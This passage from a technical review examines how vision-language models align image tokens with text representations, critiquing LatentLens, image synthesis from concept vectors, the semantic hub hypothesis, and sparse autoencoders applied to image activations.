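Another method is to compare image tokens with the vectors that the model looks up for words at its input, which Krojer and colleagues call EmbeddingLens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) uses a similar tool and reports higher recall of object labels at shallow and middle layers. It concludes that patch vectors contain object-level meaning before the language model processes them. However, its criterion is generous, because a label counts as found if it is among the top five words for any of the 576 patches, which allows 2,880 attempts.

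Input vectors represent words without context. "Bank" has the same one beside a river and in a sentence about loans. LatentLens compares image tokens with words in context instead:

1. The language model processes about three million captions of photographs. For each word in its sentence, LatentLens stores the activations at eight layers, up to a limit of 20 per vocabulary token.
2. The VLM processes a picture, and LatentLens takes an image token's activation at the layer of interest.
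3. It computes the cosine between this activation and every stored one, whichever of the eight layers the stored one comes from.
4. It returns the five nearest words with their captions. A patch of a church tower, for example, might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by pairing three language models with three vision encoders and training only the adapter. They also included six ready-made VLMs. GPT-5 judged whether the five words from each method fitted a marked image patch. Across all models and layers, it judged 68 percent of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32 percent with EmbeddingLens and 24 percent with the logit lens.

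Much of the difference between the logit lens and LatentLens depends on the layer. In the nine trained models, the logit lens made fewer than 25 percent of tokens interpretable at the lower layers. At layers 24 and 30, it reached 60 to 80 percent in the three models built on OLMo, an open language model. LatentLens stayed between 60 and 85 percent at almost every layer, including the input, in almost every model. Training on captions inside the vision encoder can't be the whole explanation, because one of the encoders, DINOv2, was trained without text, and training the adapter was enough to make its patches interpretable.

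The 68 percent is probably too high in absolute terms. One fitting word out of five is enough to count as a success, and that word may name something elsewhere in the picture or a related idea. The stored words also come from captions of photographs, so a random one would fit a photograph more often than a random item from the full vocabulary, which includes word fragments and punctuation. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the judgments. Scoring random words from the same captions would provide a baseline. These problems are less likely to explain why the score is steady across layers, because the captions and the judge are the same at every layer.

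LatentLens also found that image tokens at the input mostly resemble words as they appear at layer 8 or 16, rather than at the input. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. In one model built on Qwen2, the nearest words came from layer 16 at every stage of the image's processing. Comparing image and word activations only at layer 1 would therefore miss some of the resemblance. A plausible reason for the leap is that the vision encoder has already combined information across patches, whereas a word takes in its context over several layers of the language model.

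### Synthesising an image from a word

Wybitul and colleagues compare image and text activations at the same layer, but they start with a word and construct a picture that matches it, rather than looking for words that match a picture.

They first take the activation of a word such as "Jupiter" at the chosen layer, averaged over its tokens if there are several, and subtract the average for 100 other words. The result is the concept vector. They represent a picture by a weighted average of its patches:

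rep(image) = Σ αᵢ (pᵢ − b)

Here pᵢ is the activation of patch i, and b is the average patch activation for a plain grey image. The weights αᵢ sum to 1 and are larger for patches that are near the centre or already similar to the concept vector.

An optimiser starts from a grey image and changes it for 600 steps to increase the cosine between rep(image) and the concept vector. This could easily produce meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of the model. To discourage them, the method builds the image from layers of different resolutions, from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels, and adds random shifts and noise at each step. GPT-5, which plays no part in the optimisation, then tries to name what the image shows. If it recognises Jupiter, the vector for the word must have led the optimiser to visual features of the planet, unless the image contains the planet's written name.

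Wybitul and colleagues tested more than 100 concepts in 13 categories at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50 percent of the animals, 70 percent of the seasons, 50 percent of the activities and 30 percent of the celebrations. At every layer, it recognised almost none of the famous people, nationalities or tasks for language models, such as translating or refusing.

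These rates depend on telling GPT-5 the category, as in "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?" Without that hint, only animals did well consistently, at about 45 percent in layers 1 and 5. Objects reached 25 percent in those layers and 40 percent at layer 10, and activities rose from 15 percent at layer 1 to 30 percent at layer 10. Wybitul and colleagues argue that chance is negligible because most categories allow dozens of answers. That is fair for animals, but a guess at the season is right a quarter of the time. There were also only four seasons, so 70 percent corresponds to about three images.

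A fixed list of answers would give a known chance level. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which uses image-generating models to turn text activations into pictures, calibrates its method this way. It counts how often CLIP ranks the intended word first among 100 names, which would happen 1 percent of the time by chance.

A recognisable image is evidence of alignment, but failure to produce one is not evidence against it, because the optimiser may have failed or the restrictions meant to keep the image natural may have ruled out the right one. The text activations may also be the problem. At layer 1, the model has had little opportunity to combine the pieces of a name like "Frida Kahlo", so their average may not represent the painter. That would not explain the failure at layer 10, but it is another reason why a result of zero for famous people doesn't establish that Gemma represents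 their faces and names separately.

### Written words in the synthesised images

From layer 1 onward, many of the synthesised images contain the concept's name or other words describing it. GPT-5 can read these words, so an image containing the word "Paris" may count as a success even if it shows nothing of the city. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many images contain writing, but they note that without hints, the successes among objects and cities often involved text.

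Such an image, like the photographed page with the word "Jupiter", shows only that a typed word aligns with its printed form. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reviews evidence that vision encoders learn to read letters abruptly, and learn separately and gradually to connect written words with visual concepts. An encoder that links "Paris" to its printed letters may therefore not link it to the Eiffel Tower.

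The animal categories are the best evidence for alignment with pictures, since the published examples clearly depict animals. To show the same alignment for the other categories, someone would have to remove the images with legible writing and recalculate the rates.

### Apples, oranges and white noise

In the middle of Gemma, at layers 15 and 20, recognition rates fell to near zero for almost every category that had succeeded at earlier layers. At layers 25 and 30, animals, celebrations and cities recovered to about 15 to 25 percent with hints. The late-layer rate for animals was higher without hints, at 35 to 40 percent, so differences of this size may not mean much with only ten animals.

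A simpler test with natural photographs shows a similar gap. Wybitul and colleagues compared the concept vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of white noise, using a plain average of all patches. In Gemma's early and late layers, each word was closer to its own fruit than to the other. Between about layers 15 and 22, both words were closer to white noise than to any fruit photographs.

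With the single most similar patch instead of the average, the right fruit scored higher at every layer of Gemma, though only narrowly in the middle ones. So individual patches in those layers still distinguish apples from oranges, but averaging hides this. An average also includes what *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) calls "dead" tokens, which make up a large fraction of the image tokens at the language model's input. They are nearly the same in every image and lie far from the text embeddings.

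The optimiser has the same problem, because if noise scores higher than fruit at layer 15, raising the score need not lead toward fruit. Wybitul and colleagues replaced their weighted average with a plain one, and the collapse remained. However, their weighting was already close to plain at those layers. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour similar patches, and they used 0.5 at layers 10 to 25 and 0.005 at layers 1, 5 and 30. At 0.5, a patch whose cosine is 0.2 higher gets only about 1.5 times the weight (e^0.4). At 0.005, it gets practically all the weight. Using the sharp weighting at layers 15 and 20 would be a more informative test. The temperature can't be the sole cause, because layer 10 also used 0.5 and still produced recognisable animals.

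InternVL 3 8B, another VLM, shows no collapse. Its synthesised animals remain recognisable in the middle layers, and it matches the words to the right fruit at every layer, whether one averages the patches or takes the best one. Something about Gemma must therefore contribute to the collapse, even if a different measure might have avoided it.

Apples and oranges differ in colour too, so the test still lacks near misses such as red apples and tomatoes.

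### The semantic hub

Wu and colleagues propose that a language model's early layers map each kind of input into a common space, the middle layers compute in it, and the last layers turn the result into output. They call this the semantic hub hypothesis, after a neuroscience model in which a central region of the brain stores meaning and separate "spokes" process sight, sound and other inputs. If they are right, an image's activations in the common space should have a higher cosine similarity with those of its own caption than with those of an unrelated one. Words from the model's dominant language, usually English, should also be able to describe this space.

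To test the first prediction, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 images and captions from COCO with LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, an early-fusion model. In both models, matching images and captions were closer than mismatched ones. They also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and applied the logit lens. In some intermediate layers, the right colour word was the top token for more than 20 percent of the patches. The question about the image's colour came before the image, so the prompt could have introduced the idea of colour into the patch activations. Their comparison with the word "white" partly guards against this.

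The results for specific objects are weaker in Chameleon. In LLaVA, patches matched the label of the object they showed much better than a random label. In Chameleon, they matched the correct label better at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless changed Chameleon's answers using words. They showed the model two colours and replaced the activations for one with a vector computed from colour words (the new colour minus the old). In the best case, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one correctly more than 80 percent of the time, across 48 combinations. Chameleon can therefore use word vectors placed at image positions, but the experiment does not show that image patches normally contain such vectors, and the segmentation result gives some reason to doubt it.

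The hypothesis fits the Mid-Layer Leap well. If the vision encoder already acts as a spoke, its output could enter the language model close to the hub, which would explain why image tokens at the input resemble the activations of words in the middle layers. Gemma's collapse fits less well, because images and text should align most at the hub.

### Measure or model

The studies disagree about LLaVA mainly because they use different measures. Krojer and colleagues applied all three of their lenses to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same model in which Neo and colleagues found words only in late layers, and LatentLens again made the most tokens interpretable. Image tokens can resemble words in context from the input onward and still take 25 layers to become decodable into the output vocabulary, so "late alignment" accurately describes only the latter.

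LatentLens can also miss alignment, so its low scores on two larger models don't necessarily mean that larger models keep images and text further apart. It made only 33 to 35 percent of tokens interpretable on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reads the image tokens through attention heads that the model uses for written text, and it raised the score for LLaVA-NeXT-34B by 40.5 points on average across layers. The two methods performed about equally well on the other models.

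Other differences remain when the measure is the same, so they must come from the models. With EmbeddingLens, 34 to 62 percent of tokens were interpretable from the input onward in the OLMo-based models, but less than 20 percent were in the Qwen2-based ones, although Krojer and colleagues used the same vision encoders and training data for both. Gemma and InternVL also differ in their middle layers under the same two tests.

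The way images enter the model also matters. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on the same data in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*. When image tokens were part of the input sequence, as in LLaVA, their activations changed smoothly from layer to layer, with the largest changes in the later layers. When each layer received image features through its own connection, the representations changed abruptly between layers. There is therefore little reason to expect alignment at the same layer in both designs.

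Studies still disagree about how much image tokens change across the layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues conclude that the tokens enter without linguistic structure and acquire it as they pass through the layers, while Krojer and colleagues found that they change very little. Suharitdamrong's group trained the whole model and Krojer's froze the language model, so they may both be right about their own models. But they also measured change differently, and nobody has yet applied both measures to a frozen model and a fine-tuned copy of it.

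## Reading image tokens with sparse autoencoders trained only on text

LatentLens compares an image token with whole words in context, while a text-only SAE breaks the token into parts. The SAE is trained only on text activations before being applied to image tokens, so it can learn only directions that the language model uses for text. If it reconstructs an image token accurately from a few latents, the token must consist largely of those directions, and the latents' descriptions indicate which ones.

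Accurate reconstruction of an image token is evidence of a common concept only if the SAE uses about as few latents as it does for a text token, and those latents fit the picture. The number of latents matters because a dictionary of 16,000 directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions can approximate almost any vector if it may use enough of them. Their meaning matters too. If the SAE rebuilt the lighthouse photograph from three latents for tax law, the reconstruction would be accurate and sparse but wouldn't show that the image and text share a concept.

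### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known result of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The training data resembled Claude's pretraining text and contained no images. One latent in the largest SAE responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also activates on photographs of the bridge.

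Three other latents, for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, also activate on relevant images, as do two for computer security. The latent for unsafe code activates on pictures of people bypassing security measures, and the one for software backdoors activates on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These two are the most surprising because a hidden camera looks nothing like code, so whatever the images and the code have in common must be fairly abstract.

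Templeton and colleagues selected these six latents from almost 39 million and showed example images for them. They had another Claude model grade about 1,000 text activations for each of the four main latents, and the strong activations nearly always fitted the description. They report no such grading or other rates for images, so the examples show that text latents can transfer to images, but not how often they do.

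Some latents activated strongly on many images regardless of content, so the researchers removed every latent that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of those left, the Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active on a picture of the bridge, followed by two for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. The right latent is very unlikely to have come first among millions by chance. But comparing against a single picture can't remove every irrelevant latent, and the need for this step suggests that some of the latents an image activates have little to do with its content.

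*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming the latent after the Golden Gate Bridge, because the text is usually about something else when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues also found weaker activations on similar bridges and other monuments, so a strong activation on a photograph is much better evidence of the Golden Gate Bridge than a weak one. Photographs of other suspension bridges would be a useful comparison.

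They also tested how the latent affects Claude's output, but only in text. When they fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This doesn't show that the latent has the same effect when a photograph activates it.

A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes "cross-modal" latents for eyes, dogs and cats that activate on drawings made of typed characters or SVG code, a text format for graphics. The model receives these drawings as text tokens, so the latents link words to shapes without any image tokens.

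### A language model that never saw an image

Claude 3 Sonnet had already been trained on images, which may have shaped the features that the SAE found in text. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided this problem by freezing the language model. They connected CLIP's vision encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, through a linear adapter. They trained only the adapter, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. The combined model works, but less well than LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was fine-tuned. On GQA, a test about photographs, it answered 39.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for LLaVA-1.5.

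Venhoff and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the layers of Gemma 2. These SAEs remained valid because the language model was frozen. Fine-tuning might have moved the model's directions, and a poor reconstruction could then have simply meant that the SAEs were out of date. Freezing also ensures that any text latent that fits the photograph existed before the model received images.

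The SAEs come from the base version of Gemma 2, but the model is the instruction-tuned version. The text comparison used the same tuned model, so this mismatch should affect both the image and text results.

At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues took three measurements on an image's 256 tokens:

- The reconstruction error is the average of ‖v − SAE(v)‖² over the image tokens v.
- The sparsity measure is the fraction of the dictionary's latents that are active on an average token.
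- The match rate is the share of images for which at least one of the three strongest latents has a fitting description, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Before choosing the three latents, they excluded latents active on more than 5 percent of the images or more than 0.5 percent of the original text data. They used 5,000 examples to measure error and sparsity and 1,000 to measure the match rate.

For comparison, they turned each example into text that gave Gemma the answer, followed by the question. A photograph of a lighthouse with a question about its colour would become something like "Consider the following information: the lighthouse is white. What colour is the lighthouse?"

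In the early layers, image tokens had high reconstruction error and many active latents, and the latents' descriptions rarely matched the image. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before this point and fully mapped onto them by the time they reach it.

"Fully" is too strong. As with LatentLens, a single fitting description is enough for a match, so the score's rise across layers is better evidence than its level. The text runs show roughly how high the score can go, but not how high it would be by chance. Measuring that would require judging the same descriptions against a different picture.

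The result seems to contradict LatentLens. Krojer and colleagues also froze the language model and trained only the adapter, yet they found most image tokens interpretable at the input. The Mid-Layer Leap could explain the difference. If image tokens at the input resemble words as they appear at layer 8 or 16, an SAE trained on text at layer 1 will not reconstruct them well, but one trained at layer 16 might. Applying every layer's SAE to the image tokens of every other layer would test this with little compute. The Mid-Layer Leap wouldn't explain the alignment at layer 1 that Wybitul and colleagues found in Gemma 3, because they compared images and words at the same layer, but Gemma 3's training on images might.

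### Dolphins, clouds and cloud computing

Most VLMs fine-tune the language model, so it matters whether an SAE trained on text still works afterward. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested this in a LessWrong forum post that they call a work in progress. They applied SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the earlier Google model Gemma-2B, to a LLaVA-type model that Intel had built from Gemma-2B. The images were small pictures from CIFAR-100, with 100 pictures for each of its 100 classes.

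They removed latents with more than 1,000 occurrences across the collection, then listed those that turned up in the most pictures of each class. These are the top latents for four classes, with the number of pictures out of 100:

| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Oceanic fauna (77) |
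| Skyscraper | Real estate and office space (11) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Boy | Sports teams and community organisations (17) | Cultural or traditional clothing (87) | Clothing (89) |
| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The latents for dolphins change from ones about recipes to ones about sea animals, and the other classes improve similarly. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the latent for underwater animals appeared in other classes, but their filter limits this. If each picture counts once, a latent that appears in 88 dolphin pictures can appear in at most 912 of the other 9,900, or about 9 percent. The latent is therefore much more common in dolphin pictures than in the others.

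Pictures of clouds are harder to interpret. At layer 12, the second most common latent, active in 89 of the 100 pictures, has the description "Terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure", although the pictures show no servers. The description may be too narrow, and the latent may respond to the word "cloud" in every sense. Or the image tokens may resemble the word so closely that they also activate its unrelated meaning. In either case, a picture of a cloud and a text about data centres would share a latent without sharing a theme. Other matches look like errors, such as a latent for skin ageing that is active in 59 of the cloud pictures at layer 10.

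The descriptions that fit are also broad. Dolphins activate latents for sea animals in general, possibly because the dictionary is small. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE trained on Claude tends to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in text reaches about one over the number of latents in use. If the same rule held for Gemma, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would cover only concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens. It would probably have to represent a lighthouse with latents for buildings and the sea. Even the largest Claude SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. So a model may represent the lighthouse in a photograph even if a text-only SAE has no latent for it.

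Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise the class of a picture from its latents. It did best at layer 10 and came close to the vision encoder's score. This shows that the latents retain information about the class, but not that they represent it as text concepts. For example, a classifier could learn to predict "dolphin" from the latent for cooking recipes, and at layer 0 it would be right fairly often.

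### Image tokens in Llama, and an adapter trained to fit

Image tokens don't always become text-like in late layers, even when the language model is frozen. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on two sizes of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3.1 8B, pairing each with CLIP and with two vision encoders trained without captions, DINOv2 and I-JEPA. Image tokens in Gemma again became text-like, though only near the end of the network, but in Llama they never did. Llama's error and number of active latents stayed high at every layer, and its match rate stayed low.

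The Llama-based models could still answer questions about images. With CLIP, Llama scored 41.3 percent on GQA and the smaller Gemma scored 43 percent. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, Llama scored 76.3 percent and Gemma 81.6 percent. A language model can therefore use image tokens that its text dictionary describes poorly. Llama may process images along directions that are seldom active on text, or the SAE may be failing to detect text features that are present.

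Kravets and colleagues then trained new adapters to fit the dictionary, with a method they call VISTA. The adapter's loss becomes

L = L_text + L_SAE

where L_text is the usual loss on the model's written answers, and L_SAE is the text-only SAE's reconstruction error on the image tokens, averaged over the first five layers. The language model, the vision encoder and the SAEs all stay fixed. With this loss, image tokens had text-like error and sparsity from the first layer in every language model. The match rate roughly tripled in the smaller Gemma with DINOv2, and Llama's rose to a similar level.

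This shows that a linear adapter can map images to Llama's text features. It isn't evidence that ordinary VLMs align images with text features, because the training minimised the same error that the researchers then measured. The unconstrained Llama model shows that ordinary training doesn't necessarily find such an adapter.

An adapter could also achieve low error by mapping every patch to one typical text activation, which the SAE would rebuild easily whatever the picture showed. L_text prevents this extreme because the model still has to tell pictures apart. The match rate is more convincing than the error because it wasn't part of the loss, and it stayed about the same on 500 images from outside the usual range of photographs.

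With VISTA, the smaller Gemma usually did slightly worse, while Llama improved on most tests. Llama's GQA score with DINOv2 rose from 41 to 51.6 percent. Images may be easier for Llama to use when they are represented as text features, although Kravets and colleagues suggest that the extra loss may simply act as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps training from settling on a poor solution.

They also edited the image tokens. To turn a cat into a dog, they added the decoder direction of a dog latent to the patches showing the cat. Another language model scored the resulting description from 0 (the edit failed) to 2 (it worked and left the rest of the scene alone). Across 100 pictures, replacement averaged 1.46 with VISTA and DINOv2. With an adapter trained without the SAE loss, it averaged only 0.06, so the text directions had almost no effect on those image tokens.

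With CLIP the order was reversed, at 0.18 with VISTA and 0.38 without it, probably because CLIP spreads information across the image. In the smaller Gemma, the image token with the strongest activation for an object lay inside the object's bounding box 93 percent of the time with DINOv2 but only 20 percent with CLIP. Editing the cat's patches may therefore leave information about the cat in other tokens. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Neo and colleagues, who removed objects from LLaVA's descriptions by replacing the tokens at and near the objects' patches, even though LLaVA also uses CLIP. The token with the strongest activation may not hold most of the information about an object.

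### What a high reconstruction error means

Much of the case for late alignment depends on reconstruction error, which is only a proxy for whether concepts match. Suppose an SAE without biases has one latent for each of the first two coordinates and none for the third. The word "lighthouse" has the activation (3, 1, 0). An image patch of a lighthouse has (3, 1, 4), because every image token has an extra 4 in the third coordinate. The latents take the values 3 and 1 for both, so the concepts match perfectly, but the squared error is 0 for the word and 16 for the patch. The whole error comes from a shift common to all image tokens, which is one form of the modality gap.

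Activation length causes a similar problem. Venhoff and colleagues didn't divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation. If an image token points in the same direction as a word but is five times as long, and the SAE misses both by the same percentage, the image token's error is 25 times as large. Length can also change the number of active latents. In the earlier toy SAE, where each latent has a bias of −0.5, the activation (3, 0.2) turns on one latent, while (15, 1) turns on two.

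A difference in vector length also matters less to the language model than to the SAE. Gemma and Llama rescale each vector to a standard size before every attention and MLP layer, so those layers receive nearly the same input whatever the vector's original length. A shift still affects their input because it changes the vector's direction, which rescaling leaves nearly unchanged.

The best reply is that the latents' descriptions follow the same pattern as the reconstruction error. If the right latents were active in early layers and only a shift raised the error, the match rate should already be high there. In Gemma it rises late, and in Llama it stays low along with the other measures. Chen and colleagues didn't use reconstruction error at all, and at layer 0 they still found latents about recipes where they should have found latents about dolphins.

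This reply is good but not conclusive. The match rate counts only the three strongest latents, so a shift that strongly activates irrelevant latents could push the lighthouse latent into fourth place. The filter for common latents would remove the irrelevant ones only if they were active on more than 5 percent of the images. Sparsity is inconclusive too, because pictures may need more latents than words for reasons unrelated to alignment. *Prisma (2025)* reports more than 500 active latents per patch for SAEs trained on a CLIP vision encoder, compared with 12 to 74 per token for the language model GPT-2 Small, though it adds that training methods borrowed from language may be partly responsible.

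A better test would subtract the average image activation at each layer, add the average text activation, and rescale the result to the typical length of a text activation before applying the SAE. If image tokens then had low error and descriptions that fit in the early layers, the late convergence would have come from the modality gap. If the descriptions still didn't fit, the case for late alignment would be much stronger. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs would suit this test because they cover Gemma 3, the model in which Wybitul and colleagues found pictures of animals aligned with words at layer 1.

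## Sparse autoencoders trained on image and text tokens together

A text-only SAE can describe an image token only with directions that the language model uses for text. This makes it a good test of whether image tokens have become text-like, but it is poor at showing what else they contain. In Llama, for example, image tokens never fitted the text-only SAE's dictionary, yet the model could still answer questions about pictures. A joint SAE, trained on both image and text activations, can have latents for wet rock or evening light even if no text direction matches them.

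A joint SAE also gives different evidence about shared concepts. Its loss allows separate latents for lighthouses in photographs and lighthouses in captions, so if it learns a single latent for both, one direction was good enough to reconstruct the activations of both kinds of token. But the latents come without descriptions, so researchers have to work out what each one means in images and in text.

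### Mix, balance and caption style

*SAE-V* (2025) tested how much the training data matter. For each of several models, Lou, Li and colleagues trained one SAE on 100,000 samples of plain text from the Pile and another on 100,000 samples from Obelics, a collection of web documents that mix images with text. They applied both to inputs with images. On the early-fusion model Chameleon-7B, the text-only SAE activated 24,758 of its 131,072 latents on an average token, and its reconstructions were worse than replacing every activation with zero. The SAE trained on Obelics activated 50 latents on an average token and reconstructed the activations much better.

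Lou and colleagues attribute the failure to image tokens that the text-only SAE had never seen. Unfamiliar tokens can't explain the huge number of active latents by themselves, because the text-only SAE activated only 62 latents on Anole, a close variant of Chameleon. Its reconstructions on Anole were still worse than outputting all zeros, which supports including images in the training data. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the joint SAE also had lower reconstruction loss than the text-only SAE, but it needed about twice as many active latents (192.5 against 94.5).

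*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* starts from an existing text dictionary and continues training it on a VLM's activations for 50,000 image-question pairs. In the early layers, training on the image tokens or the full sequence rotated the decoder directions more than training on the text tokens did. A latent that represented towers in the original dictionary may therefore represent something else afterwards, so its old description needs checking.

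The balance between image and text tokens matters because the loss is an average over tokens. If an SAE were trained on every token of the lighthouse photograph and its twelve-word description, 576 of 588 tokens, or 98 percent, would come from the image, so learning text concepts well would reduce the loss very little. Rajaram and colleagues therefore balanced the two kinds of token. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, used more text tokens than image tokens, with about 295 million tokens of plain text and 55 million image tokens, not counting the captions and questions that accompany the images.

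Training on equal numbers of image and text tokens doesn't guarantee equal coverage of concepts, since hundreds of patches may show the same sky. Coverage also depends on the style of the text. Captions mostly name what is visible, so they often mention towers and waves but seldom navigation or shipping law. An SAE trained on them might have no latents for half the concepts in an encyclopaedia's definition of a lighthouse.

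### Line of Sight and its splice tests

Rajaram and colleagues studied LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which joins CLIP's vision encoder to the language model Vicuna 7B. They trained one SAE on the residual stream at each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The training data was 1.5 billion tokens from ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images. About five of each SAE's roughly 32,000 latents are active per token, compared with 192.5 in SAE-V.

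To test the SAEs, they spliced reconstructions into the running model in place of the real activations and measured how well it still predicted held-out captions. The usual score is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L_model is the normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss with activations set to zero. Rajaram and colleagues describe their scores as fairly competitive with those of SAEs for language models. The score is lenient, because setting activations to zero is so destructive. If the three losses were 1 for the normal model, 2 with reconstructions and 9 with zeros, the SAE would recover 7/8 of the loss and still double it.

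The harder tests were three sets of questions about images: MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. On these, using reconstructions only at the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly, but using them at all positions reduced it to near chance.

The image result is weaker evidence at the later layers. In a separate experiment, the same researchers set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, and the model's descriptions remained almost as coherent. If the model has already extracted the relevant information from the image by then, even a bad reconstruction at layer 20 could pass the test. The result at layer 8 would be the most informative.

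Better evidence for the image side comes from directions that separate two ImageNet classes, such as hay and pizza. Rajaram and colleagues computed each direction as the difference between the two classes' average image activations. Fewer than 100 latents approximated each direction well, far fewer than a random direction needed, and those latents were active on images of the right class. The dictionary did much worse on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. The resulting changes in activation involved hundreds of latents with no apparent connection to the wrong answer.

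The researchers attribute the text-side result to a mismatch between the training captions and the multiple-choice questions, which is plausible because the SAEs did well on held-out captions. But five latents may also be too few for a token in a complicated question, and errors at many text positions could add up as the model writes its answer. Training a second SAE at the same sparsity on questions would help distinguish these explanations.

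The text latents are reliable mainly on text that resembles a caption. Latents shared between a photograph of a lighthouse and "a white lighthouse on a rocky shore" are reasonable evidence of overlap. But if the photograph shares none with a paragraph on the history of navigation, the SAE may have failed to represent the paragraph. Researchers can check for this by measuring the reconstruction error on the paragraph before comparing latents.

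### Human ratings of latents and neurons

Rajaram and colleagues used expert raters to find out how many latents mean the same thing in images and text. For each latent, a rater saw images and texts, drawn from the captioned images, that activated it to different degrees. The rater described the images and the texts separately, or marked them as uninterpretable, and then decided whether the two descriptions matched. A latent with matching descriptions counted as multimodal. The raters did the same for single neurons.

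The shares of multimodal latents and multimodal neurons both rose with depth. Neurons are part of the model and don't depend on how anyone trained an SAE, so the rise probably reflects a change across LLaVA-NeXT's layers. However, the same raters judged the latents and neurons using the same examples, so a bias in the raters or examples could affect both results.

The raters found neurons almost as interpretable as latents, which is not usually the case in language models. If this holds up, the SAE adds less interpretability than one might expect. But far more neurons than latents responded meaningfully only to text, so the SAE was more useful for finding units that respond to images.

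The sample size is unclear. The appendix lists 25 latents and 50 neurons from the five layers, "for a total of 250 features". Those numbers add up to 75 if they are totals and 375 if they apply to each layer, while 250 would fit the neurons alone, at 50 per layer. Even with 25 latents per layer, a share of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference between neighbouring layers could easily be noise. Raters may also be generous in judging whether two descriptions match. Pairing the image description of one latent with the text description of another would show how often they see a match by chance.

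Yang and colleagues found a similar trend in Gemma 3 4B. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use sparse latents to predict the output of a layer's MLP (the small network that processes each position separately) from its input. Latents that combined visual and semantic concepts appeared only in the higher layers. Wybitul and colleagues had found that pictures and words were aligned in the same model from layer 1 onward. The two results may be compatible, because a transcoder describes only what one MLP adds. The residual stream can already contain an aligned vector from the vision encoder even if the early MLPs add nothing that combines the modalities.

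### Two scores in SAE-V

Lou and colleagues apply two automatic measures to SAEs from layer 16 of LLaVA-NeXT-7B and layer 8 of Chameleon-7B, instead of classifying latents by their descriptions. The simpler measure counts a latent as co-occurring in a sample if it is active on at least one text token and at least one image token. Co-occurrence, like an even modality score, doesn't show that the latent stands for one concept.

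The other measure is a cross-modal weight. For each latent, it takes the five text tokens and the five image tokens that activate it most strongly, pairs them by rank, and averages their cosine similarity:

w = (cos(t₁, v₁) + … + cos(t₅, v₅)) / 5

Here t and v are the model's full activations for text and image tokens. Because the cosine also depends on everything else in those activations, the weight can be low even for a perfectly shared latent. Suppose the latent's direction is the first coordinate, a text token has the activation (3, 4, 0), and an image token has (3, 0, 4). Both have the same component along the latent's direction, but their cosine is 9/25 = 0.36. A vector common to all tokens would raise the weight of every latent.

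Lou and colleagues do not report what share of latents is multimodal under either measure. They validate the measures by using them to choose which patches of an image to keep. When they kept the top 25 percent of patches by cross-modal weight, the model could still classify close to 70 percent of ImageNet pictures. It did about as well when they kept the patches with the most active latents, and worse with the co-occurrence rule. The test therefore shows that the SAE can locate the important parts of a picture, but gives little reason to think that the latents chosen by either cross-modal measure share a meaning.

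They also used the scores to select data for further training of LLaVA-NeXT. When trained on the 20 percent of samples with the highest cross-modal weights, the model reached 108 percent of its score with the full dataset. Selecting samples by their number of active latents also beat random selection in most cases, so again the benefit need not come from shared concepts.

### The LLaVA SAE of Zhang and colleagues

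Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained an SAE on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, whose language model is Llama 3 8B. The SAE has 131,072 latents and keeps the top 256 for each token. They trained it on the roughly 779,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-NeXT-8B, in their original format of images with questions and answers. This should make the SAE better suited to questions than one trained on captions, but they did not run the same splice tests.

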